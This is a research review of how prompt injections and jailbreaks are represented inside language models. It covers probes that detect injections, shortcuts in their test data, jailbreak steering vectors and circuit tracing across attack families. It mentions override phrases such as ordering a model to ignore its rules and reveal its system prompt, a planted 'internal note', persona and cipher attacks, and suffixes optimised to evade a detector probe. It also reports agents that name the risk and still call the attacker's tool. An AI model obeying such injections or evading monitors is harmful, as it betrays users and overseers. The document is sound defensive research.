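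Gupta and Tembey suggest that some signals reflect recognition of an injection, while others reflect its influence on the reply. A blunt injection is easy to recognise and so easy to reject, but a subtle one may influence the reply without being recognised. Some of their examples fit this. Qwen refused an order to ignore all rules and reveal its system prompt, but obeyed an "internal note" in a support ticket that asked for administrator addresses instead of a summary.

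The exposure probe fits the explanation less well. Like PIShield, it is a linear classifier that reads the end of the prompt and is trained on labels for whether an injection is present, but it gave the opposite result. The most obvious remaining difference is the training data. PIShield was trained on pairs of clean and injected prompts, and the exposure probe was trained on agent runs. Whether a detector responds more strongly to failed or successful attacks may therefore depend on the injections in its training data as well as on what it measures.

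The Jacobian lens result has a simpler possible cause. Some of its measurements come from the first 20 tokens of the reply. A model that rejects an attack may begin by warning about it, which would raise the score for words such as "injection".

The choice of attacks also matters. To get more successes, Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed attacks with stronger versions, which added a sentence telling the model to treat the embedded instruction as the controlling request. These replacements make up 7 percent of the successful attacks on Qwen (53) and 41 percent of those on Gemma (234). A detector that responded to the added sentence would therefore appear to track success, especially on Gemma. This could explain part of the exposure probe's result, because its gap was 0.06 on Qwen and 0.24 on Gemma. It can't explain much of Attention Tracker's result, because its gap was about 0.25 on both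 models.

Gupta and Tembey call the study an early indicator. They tested two fairly small models with one explicit prompt format and had to adapt several methods to fit it. The Attention Tracker result is the most convincing, partly because a model can't follow an injected command without attending to it.

### Recognising an injection and following it

A model can recognize a prompt injection without mentioning it, though the evidence here is a single case. Gupta and Tembey describe an example from the Anthropic paper in which Claude Opus 4.5 received suspicious search results. The Jacobian lens showed that the model had internally identified them as a prompt injection, but it did not mention this in its output.

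A model can also describe the danger in its reasoning and still fail to defend against it. Dong and colleagues examined 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B had just read an injection and the exposure probe had flagged it. They took the turns from the settings where attacks worked best and had GPT-5.4 judge the model's reasoning and next action. In 47.0 percent of the turns, the reasoning identified the risk but the model did not defend against it successfully. In another 30.9 percent, the reasoning did not mention the risk, and in the other 22.1 percent, the model rejected the injected task and acted safely.

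The 47 percent figure includes turns in which the model only prepared the attacker's task, and an agent may still recover later, so it is not a rate of successful attacks. Dong and colleagues used the safe turns to predict which attacks would eventually fail. When they predicted failure, they were right 92.9 percent of the time, but they identified only 47.8 percent of the failures. If both rates refer to the same 634 turns, about 140 of the 494 turns without a successful defence belonged to attacks that failed anyway.

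The exposure signal seems to arise before a model learns to act as an assistant. Probes on the base versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B reached AUROCs of 0.964 and 0.945 on new combinations of application, attack and system prompt. Dong and colleagues conclude that models gain the information in pretraining, but that later training does not reliably connect it to safe behaviour.

They then tried to make that connection by adding a short text at the start of the model's reasoning, warning that the tool output might contain an injected task. When they added the warning only after the probe raised an alarm, attack success on Qwen3-8B fell from 47.2 to 2.9 percent. Adding it at every turn, without the probe, lowered success to 3.6 percent. The warning therefore provides the protection, and the probe mainly avoids unnecessary warnings. With the probe, the model completed 69.1 percent of ordinary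 tasks, compared with 54.3 percent when the warning was always present. This is a useful defence, but it does not show that the model itself uses the exposure signal to decide what to do.

Even the warning did not always work. In some of the remaining failures, the model correctly wrote that it must ignore the injected task and then called the attacker's tool.

In *BASIS*, Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested the difference between an attack's presence and its success more directly by training a separate probe for each. Both probes use how each attention head divides its attention between the developer's instruction and the data. The existence probe learns to distinguish clean prompts from attacks. The breach probe is trained only on attacks and learns to distinguish those the model followed from those it resisted.

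Across six models and four tasks, the existence probe detected injections with an AUROC of 1.000, but its score was a weaker predictor of which attacks would succeed. Qin and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.707 for that prediction, compared with 0.953 for the breach probe.

Given a weak instruction to classify a text's sentiment, Qwen3-8B resisted 322 of 500 attacks on its own. A defence that rejects every detected injection would block all 322, although the model would have completed the user's task. Rejecting inputs only when both probes flagged them cut these unnecessary rejections to 12.4 percent and let 1.6 percent of all attacks succeed.

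Qin and colleagues also conclude that recognition and hijacking are distinct internal phenomena, because the two probes rely on largely different heads. On Qwen3-8B, the existence probe typically used about 10 heads and the breach probe 100 to 300. Part of this difference comes from the training settings, which penalised extra heads 60 times more strongly in the existence probe. Still, that probe kept its perfect score with very few heads, while the breach probe gradually lost accuracy as the penalty increased, so whether an attack succeeds probably does depend on information spread over more of the model.

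The breach probe may also rely on a shortcut. Qin and colleagues used six versions of each task's instruction, and the strongest versions usually cut attack success by 30 to 70 percentage points. One probe seems to have covered all six versions of a task, so it could have predicted many outcomes by recognising which version of the instruction was used. When the researchers optimised suffixes to evade the probe, the share of successful attacks it caught fell from 94.0 to 73.3 percent.

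### Shortcuts in the test data

In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) found that a detector can pass the usual test for exposure probes without any access to the model. They tested six open models using Dong and colleagues' method, in which the positive examples are moments when an agent has just read an injection. The negative examples are other moments in the same attacked runs, before or after the injection arrived. In AgentDojo, injections arrive at predictable points and usually make the tool output longer.

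Kale and Vishwanath therefore trained a classifier on seven numbers, four describing the position in the conversation and three describing the length of its parts. The classifier's AUROC was 0.91 to 0.98, close to the probes' 0.97 to 1.00. With only the four position numbers, its AUROC was 0.80 to 0.86.

Dong and colleagues tried to rule out shortcuts by testing on new applications, attacks and system prompts. They argued that a small gap between training and test scores was a sign that the probe did not depend on shortcuts. That argument works only for shortcuts that are absent from the test data, and the position and length of injections are informative there too.

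Kale and Vishwanath measured the effect of the injection itself by comparing each attacked moment with its "clean twin", the same moment in a run of the same task without an injection. In this comparison, the seven numbers gave an AUROC of only 0.65 to 0.75. The probes' median AUROC on new tasks in familiar applications fell from 0.99 to 0.87, so the probes had detected something about the injection as well as the conversation around it.

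These results weaken the claim that a model "knows" about an injection whenever the exposure probe flags one. They matter most for the 30.9 percent of turns in which Qwen3-8B wrote nothing about the risk. The 47 percent figure is less affected because the model described the risk in those turns.

Li and colleagues found a similar problem in a model that reads web pages as screenshots. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, placed banners with malicious instructions on the screenshots and trained a probe on the activations of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It distinguished pages with these banners from clean pages with an AUROC of 0.998. They then changed only what the banner contained:

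| Banner | AUROC against clean pages | AUROC of the malicious banner against this one |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured rectangle without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe evidently detected text in a banner and could not distinguish malicious instructions from gibberish. But it ranked malicious instructions somewhat above harmless ones, so it may have responded partly to meaning. The evidence is limited because there were only 20 test runs and five harmless instructions. The gibberish kept the punctuation and mix of capitals of the malicious text, so the probe may have learned to recognise that style.

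For injections in text, Li and colleagues got an AUROC of 1.000 from four numbers. This result is less damaging than it sounds, because one of the numbers was the difference in length between a prompt and its clean version, which is zero for every clean prompt and positive for every injected one. No deployed detector would have that information.

Detectors can also learn which dataset a prompt came from. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 18 datasets of injections, jailbreaks, harmful requests and ordinary prompts. Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text, so recognising one of these datasets is enough to give the right answer. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.996 when its training and test examples came from the same datasets. When Fomin left out a whole dataset during training and tested on it, the score fell to 0.912. Across four models, the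 drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 percentage points.

To find the shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, which describes each activation as a combination of rarely active features. A classifier gives each feature $j$ a weight $w_j$. Fomin retrained it without each dataset $i$ in turn and calculated how much of the weight always remained:

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

If a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full classifier but only 0.2 when the classifier is trained without the Enron emails, its retention is at most 0.1. Fomin would call it a shortcut, because its usefulness depends on one dataset. By this measure, between 28 and 44 percent of the most important features were shortcuts. Some of these may be genuine signs of attack, since one dataset may contain the only examples of a particular technique, and a classifier trained without that dataset would have no examples from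 which to learn to use the matching feature.

### Training on matched harmless cases

One way to remove a shortcut is to train on harmless examples that share it. Kale and Vishwanath added the clean twins to the training data so position no longer predicted the answer. They also added "look-alikes", which put a harmless notice inside the formatted block that the attacks use, and included attacks without that block, so the formatting alone did not indicate an attack.

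The table gives the median percentage of each kind of text that the probes flagged. "Harmless instructions" are requests for human readers to do something, such as bring a laptop to a workshop.

| Text | Standard probe, familiar applications | Matched training, familiar applications | Standard probe, new applications | Matched training, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
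| Harmless look-alikes | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instructions | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attacks in plain text | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

The new probe also used a slightly different classifier, but this explains only part of the improvement. When trained on the original data, the new classifier still flagged 59 percent of clean twins and 95 percent of look-alikes in familiar applications.

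Clean examples helped most when they came from the same moments as the attacks. In a separate comparison, adding these twins lowered the false alarm rate on twins from 57 to 22 percent, while adding the same number of clean examples from other positions lowered it only to 45 percent. This is good evidence that the original probes used position.

The repair worked less well in applications the probe had not seen in training, where it missed many plain-text attacks. For four of the six models, though, the agent fell for far fewer of the attacks the probe missed than of those it caught. In familiar applications, the probe still flagged 49 percent of harmless notices written in two other attack formats, because the training look-alikes had covered only one format.

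A simple text classifier that only counted words in the latest tool output distinguished attacks from their twins at least as well as the probe, so matched training does not show that the remaining signal is specific to the model's internal processing. AgentDojo reuses the same attacker's bank account or email address within an application, and either detector could have learned those strings. The strings can't fully explain the probe's performance, because it still reached an AUROC of 0.92 against twins in new applications with different accounts.

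Yu and colleagues used a stricter control for their probe, which classifies a command as an instruction or as data. They reversed the formatting between training and testing, so a probe relying on quotation marks would give the wrong answer. The probe still reached an AUROC of 0.924 on Qwen2.5-7B, while a classifier using length, position, punctuation and format scored 0.508, near chance, across the two models tested. This is much better evidence that the model represents the distinction, but it does not show where that representation affects behaviour.

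In another experiment, Yu and colleagues edited Llama-3.1-8B's activations at different positions in the same 96 attacks. Without an edit, 83.3 percent of the attacks succeeded. At the end of the tool output, where a probe had an AUROC of 0.858, the edit lowered the success rate to 44.8 percent. At the injected text, where the AUROC was 0.835, the same kind of edit lowered it to 30.2 percent. An edit can therefore be more effective at a position where a probe performs slightly worse.

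## Whether attack families share a mechanism

If different attack families work through the same process inside a model, one repair might stop them all, including families nobody has invented yet. If each family has its own process, developers may need a separate repair for each. A few experiments compare families directly, and their conclusions conflict.

### One vector per jailbreak

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* applied 25 types of jailbreak to 352 harmful requests in four older chat models. For each type that worked well on a model, the researchers built a jailbreak vector:

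$$v_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(a_{i,j} - a_i\right)$$

Here $a_{i,j}$ is the activation for request $i$ with jailbreak $j$ added, and $a_i$ is the activation for the same request alone. Both come from a middle layer, at the last token of the instruction. The vectors' cosine similarities were mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, even for jailbreaks whose texts had little in common.

The researchers then took 20 successful examples of each type and subtracted one type's vector from the activations at every token. All the vectors had the same length. Vectors from one type also blocked most jailbreaks of the other types. Even the vector from the gibberish suffixes of Greedy Coordinate Gradient stopped every jailbreak in the three models where they tried it.

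Adding the vectors to 70 harmful requests without a jailbreak made Vicuna 13B comply with 34 to 83 percent of them, depending on the vector, compared with 3 percent for a random vector. This increase is better evidence of a shared mechanism than the earlier drop in compliance, because disruption alone is unlikely to explain it. The researchers conclude that the jailbreaks share a component.

### A shared outcome or a shared cause

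The common component may be a result of the jailbreaks rather than the way they work. A model about to comply differs internally from one about to refuse, whichever jailbreak was used. The researchers measured activations at the end of the instruction, where the decision to refuse often forms, so each vector probably includes the loss of refusal. Subtracting it would then restore refusal under any jailbreak.

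The similarity between vectors also depends partly on how the researchers built them, because every vector subtracts the activations of plain requests. Suppose a plain request has the activation (0, 0, 1), and two unrelated jailbreaks change it to (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The jailbreak vectors are (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1), and their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{1 \times 0 + 0 \times 1 + (-1)\times(-1)}{\sqrt{2}\times\sqrt{2}} = 0.5$$

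The activation vectors for the two attacked prompts are perpendicular, yet the similarity is in the middle of the reported range. Real activations are less tidy, but a similarity of 0.5 is weak evidence of a shared mechanism without a comparison vector from a rewording that the model still refuses.

One vector in the study comes close to providing that comparison. Translating a request into Italian rarely worked as a jailbreak, succeeding on 1 to 12 percent of requests in the three models below. The table gives the average share of previously successful jailbreaks that still worked after the researchers subtracted each vector:

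| Vector subtracted | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen1.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From effective jailbreaks (range) | 0–13% | 0–14% | 0–0.4% |
| From Italian translation | 36% | 15% | 4% |
| Random | 66% | 57% | 61% |

A vector from a technique that rarely jailbreaks a model can evidently still block jailbreaks. Subtracting it may simply move the activations back towards those of a plain English request, which the model refuses. The vectors from effective jailbreaks worked better, especially in Vicuna 13B, so they probably contain something more, which could still be the loss of refusal.

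The researchers considered whether reduced activity along the harmfulness direction was the shared cause, but attacks that reduced it more did not consistently succeed more often. A prompt that casts the model as an evil confidant lowered this activity relatively little in Qwen1.5 14B and succeeded 97 percent of the time. Embedding the request in a set of poetry tasks lowered it much more in most models but succeeded only 30 percent of the time on Qwen1.5 14B.

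Planted backdoors are a useful parallel because researchers know that the triggers differ and the target behaviour is the same. A backdoor is a hidden trigger, added during training, that makes a model misbehave. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) compares the activation changes caused by different triggers that all make the model comply with harmful requests. In early layers, the similarity varied between types of trigger. From the middle layers on, it often reached 0.6 to 0.8 even between different types. The paper treats this as suggestive evidence of shared mechanisms, but we would also expect it if separate causes led to the same outcome. Comparing jailbreak vectors only in a middle layer could miss such differences in earlier layers.

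### Predicting success across attack methods

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests in five models, then trained probes on the activation at the last prompt token to predict whether each attack would succeed. When the training and test data contained the same methods, the best probes were over 80 percent accurate in three models and at least 70 percent in the other two.

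Kirch and colleagues then trained probes on the ten most successful attack methods, leaving out one method at a time. On the omitted method, average accuracy was typically below 70 percent, and many probes did worse than guessing. Only the probes for Ministral 8B, which had no explicit safety fine-tuning, transferred better. They conclude that different methods exploit distinct features of the model's representations, though they accept that there may be universal features their probes could not detect.

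A simpler possible explanation for poor transfer is that the probes may have learned which methods usually succeed. Success rates varied widely between methods. On Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the median was 4 percent and the highest was 40 percent. The researchers balanced successes and failures overall, but that doesn't remove the differences between methods. If half the methods in the balanced data succeeded 80 percent of the time and the rest 20 percent, a probe could reach 80 percent accuracy just by recognising the method. This shortcut would not help it predict the success of a new method, even if every method relied on the same mechanism. Testing a classifier that is given only the method's name would show how much of the accuracy comes from this shortcut.

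The two studies also measure different things. A jailbreak vector captures the difference between attacked requests and plain ones, while these probes distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. Both sets of results could be correct if every successful jailbreak ends in the same loss of refusal but the features that determine whether an attack succeeds vary from method to method.

### Families on a map

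Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, plotted the activations of seven jailbreak families in Llama 3.1 8B. The families occupied different regions, and some overlapped with harmless prompts, including ones that only sound dangerous. The plots compress thousands of dimensions into three, so families that look far apart could still share a direction the plots omit. Dang and colleagues say the plots alone are not enough to determine whether a shared safety direction exists.

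Plots of this kind can also suggest different explanations. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026), successful jailbreaks move towards the region of harmful requests as they pass through the layers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that jailbreaks make requests look harmless. The paper's plots do not separate the jailbreaks by family.

The defence tests in *TERM* are more informative. On Llama 3.1 8B, two defences that use precomputed steering vectors, CAST and InferAligner, blocked 100 and 85 percent of the attacks that used an amoral chatbot persona called AIM, but neither blocked any attacks written in cipher. This could mean that ciphers work through a different mechanism, or only that the defences failed to activate on them. Another steering method, AdaSteer, blocked 82 percent of the cipher attacks and at least 85 percent of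 every other family.

Dang and colleagues' own defence monitors how widely the model spreads its attention while replying, compared with when it read the prompt, and weakens or reverses one layer's update when the spread stays high. It uses no predefined direction. On the same model, it blocked 89 to 100 percent of attacks in each family while refusing only 1.4 percent of harmless requests. A single intervention can therefore stop many families without using a direction they share. The families might still share the change in attention, but that too could be a result of complying with the request.

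### Six kinds of injection

Qin and colleagues made the most direct comparison for prompt injection. They trained a separate existence probe on each of six attack types and tested each probe on all six. Five were the injection types already used to study the distraction effect, and the sixth was a false claim of system or administrator authority. They ran the test on Qwen3-8B with four combinations of task and developer instruction, and the AUROC was 1.000 in all 144 results.

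Such perfect transfer suggests that the probes detected something the attacks had in common, which could be their demand for a specific output. Nearly all the attack templates tell the model to reply with one exact string, and every attack ends with the same sentences forbidding any other output. A probe trained on fake authority claims could recognise this demand in an attack with no authority claim. The six types differ mainly in the words that introduce the command, so the test provides little evidence about whether those words have different effects inside the model.

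The matrix also covers only whether an injection is present. A probe for whether the injection succeeds would be more relevant to mechanism, but Qin and colleagues did not report the same test for their breach probe. A good version of that test would need to vary the command and its ending independently of the attack type. It would also need to balance success rates across types, or the probe could rely on the same shortcut as in the jailbreak study.

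### Grouping attacks by their circuits

As a stronger test, researchers could trace a circuit for each attack prompt, group the prompts with similar circuits, and check whether the groups match the families that people identify from the text. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), for example, sorts jailbreaks into four families and 17 "mechanisms", and gives each attack one label based on its dominant mechanism. Comparing such labels with the circuit groups would show whether they correspond to differences inside a model.

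Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, developed a method that could make this practical, called ACC++. It traces a circuit for one prompt from a single run of the model. The method begins with the components that directly affect the answer and asks why each attention head attended where it did. Before the softmax step, a head's score for attending from token $d$ to token $s$ is

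$$\sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_d \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot x_s)$$

where $x_d$ and $x_s$ are the two tokens' vectors. Each $k$ is a channel that raises the score when the first vector points along $u_k$ and the second along $v_k$, with $\sigma_k$ as its strength. Since $x_d$ and $x_s$ are sums of the outputs of earlier components, the method can calculate what each component contributes through each channel. It removes the most important contributions one by one until the head's attention to the token falls below a threshold. The removed contributions, called signals, become connections in the circuit, and the method then traces the attention heads that sent them.

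Franco and colleagues compared circuits by their Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the fraction of the two circuits' distinct connections that appear in both. If two circuits have 100 connections each and share 60, they have 140 distinct connections in total, so the distance is 1 − 60/140, or about 0.57. They then clustered the circuits by this distance.

One test used a simple grammatical task in which the model completes sentences such as "When Ann and Bob went home, Bob gave the keys to" with "Ann". The prompts had 15 different wordings and two orders of the names. GPT-2 Small's circuits formed two clean clusters, one for each order, regardless of wording. Pythia 160M's circuits formed many smaller clusters based on the wording. The same prompts can therefore fall into different groups in different models.

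One attention head in GPT-2 helped produce the answer whether the correct name came first or second, but it received very different signals in the two cases. It relied on a signal that marked the second item in a pair when the correct name came second, and on more general cues about sentence structure when the correct name came first. A comparison that only listed attention heads would have missed this difference.

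Researchers do not seem to have applied this test to attack families yet, and the Pythia result shows how it could mislead them. Attacks in one family have similar wording, which might be enough to make their circuits cluster. Researchers would need to compare them with the circuits for failed attacks and harmless requests written in the same templates. If the circuits for successful attacks are no closer to each other than to these controls, the clusters reflect the text and are little evidence of why the attacks work.

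The method also faces practical obstacles. The largest model in the main experiments was Gemma 2 2B, where only 31 percent of the signals had a description that passed the researchers' test, compared with 63 percent in GPT-2. The method does not trace what causes an MLP to send a signal. It also explains only a single predicted word, whereas a model can begin a reply with a refusal and comply later.

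### One task, many circuits

Even a perfect match between circuits and attack families would need careful interpretation, because one behaviour can have several circuits. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for small sets of connections that could solve the same name task with every other connection set to zero. They then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and were both 100 percent accurate, but they shared only 96, or 4.1 percent of the distinct connections across both sets. Across 20 searches, 7,382 connections appeared in at least one set, but only 11 appeared in every set.

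Chen and colleagues argue that these circuits are all active during normal operation, but their experiment shows only that each can do the task in isolation. A search can find a set of connections that is sufficient for the task even if the full model relies mainly on others. This problem affects ACC++ less because it traces what attention depended on in an actual run, although it could still pick one of several redundant signals.

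Chen and colleagues also found that one popular tracing method gave different circuits when they changed only the names in the prompts, which should not affect how the model solves the task. Different circuits for two attack families would therefore be weak evidence of different mechanisms unless they differed more than the circuits for trivial variations of one attack. Researchers should also check that the attacks fall into the same groups under a second tracing method.

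The best way to confirm a shared mechanism would be to disable the signals that one group of attacks shares and see whether only those attacks fail. But redundancy could hide the effect. Chen and colleagues found three connections in GPT-2 that could solve 86.7 percent of the name task on their own. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8 percent or higher, while removing any two cut it to about 31 percent.
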